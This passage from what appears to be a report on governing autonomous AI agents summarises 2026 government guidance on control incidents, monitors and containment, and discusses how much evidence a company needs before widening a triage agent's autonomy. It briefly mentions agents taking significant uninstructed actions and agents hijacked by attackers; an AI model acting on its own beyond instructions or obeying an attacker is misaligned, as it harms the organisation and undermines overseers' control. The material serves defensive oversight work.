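NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is more practical. Its ten voluntary practices cover the whole course of an incident, including securing the monitors and strengthening containment before agents resume work. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use them. The document defines a control incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. The definition therefore excludes a triage agent hijacked by an attacker, but Pellworth would still need to take many of the same steps.

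The joint guidance's further resources include the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Such a list helps a company think of what could go wrong, but Pellworth still has to decide how many accounts its agent may lock in an hour. The joint guidance also warns that OWASP's 2025 list for language models and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue focus on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

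Several of these documents recommend widening autonomy in stages, but they give no figure for how much evidence a company needs first. If analysts reviewed 300 of the agent's account locks and found no mistakes, Pellworth could be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar cases was below 1%. At 20 locks a day, that would take 15 days. But nobody might try to deceive the agent in that time, and its accuracy on ordinary cases is little evidence of how well it handles hostile ones. Before raising the limit, Pellworth should include among the 300 some planted attacks written by someone who did not build the defences.
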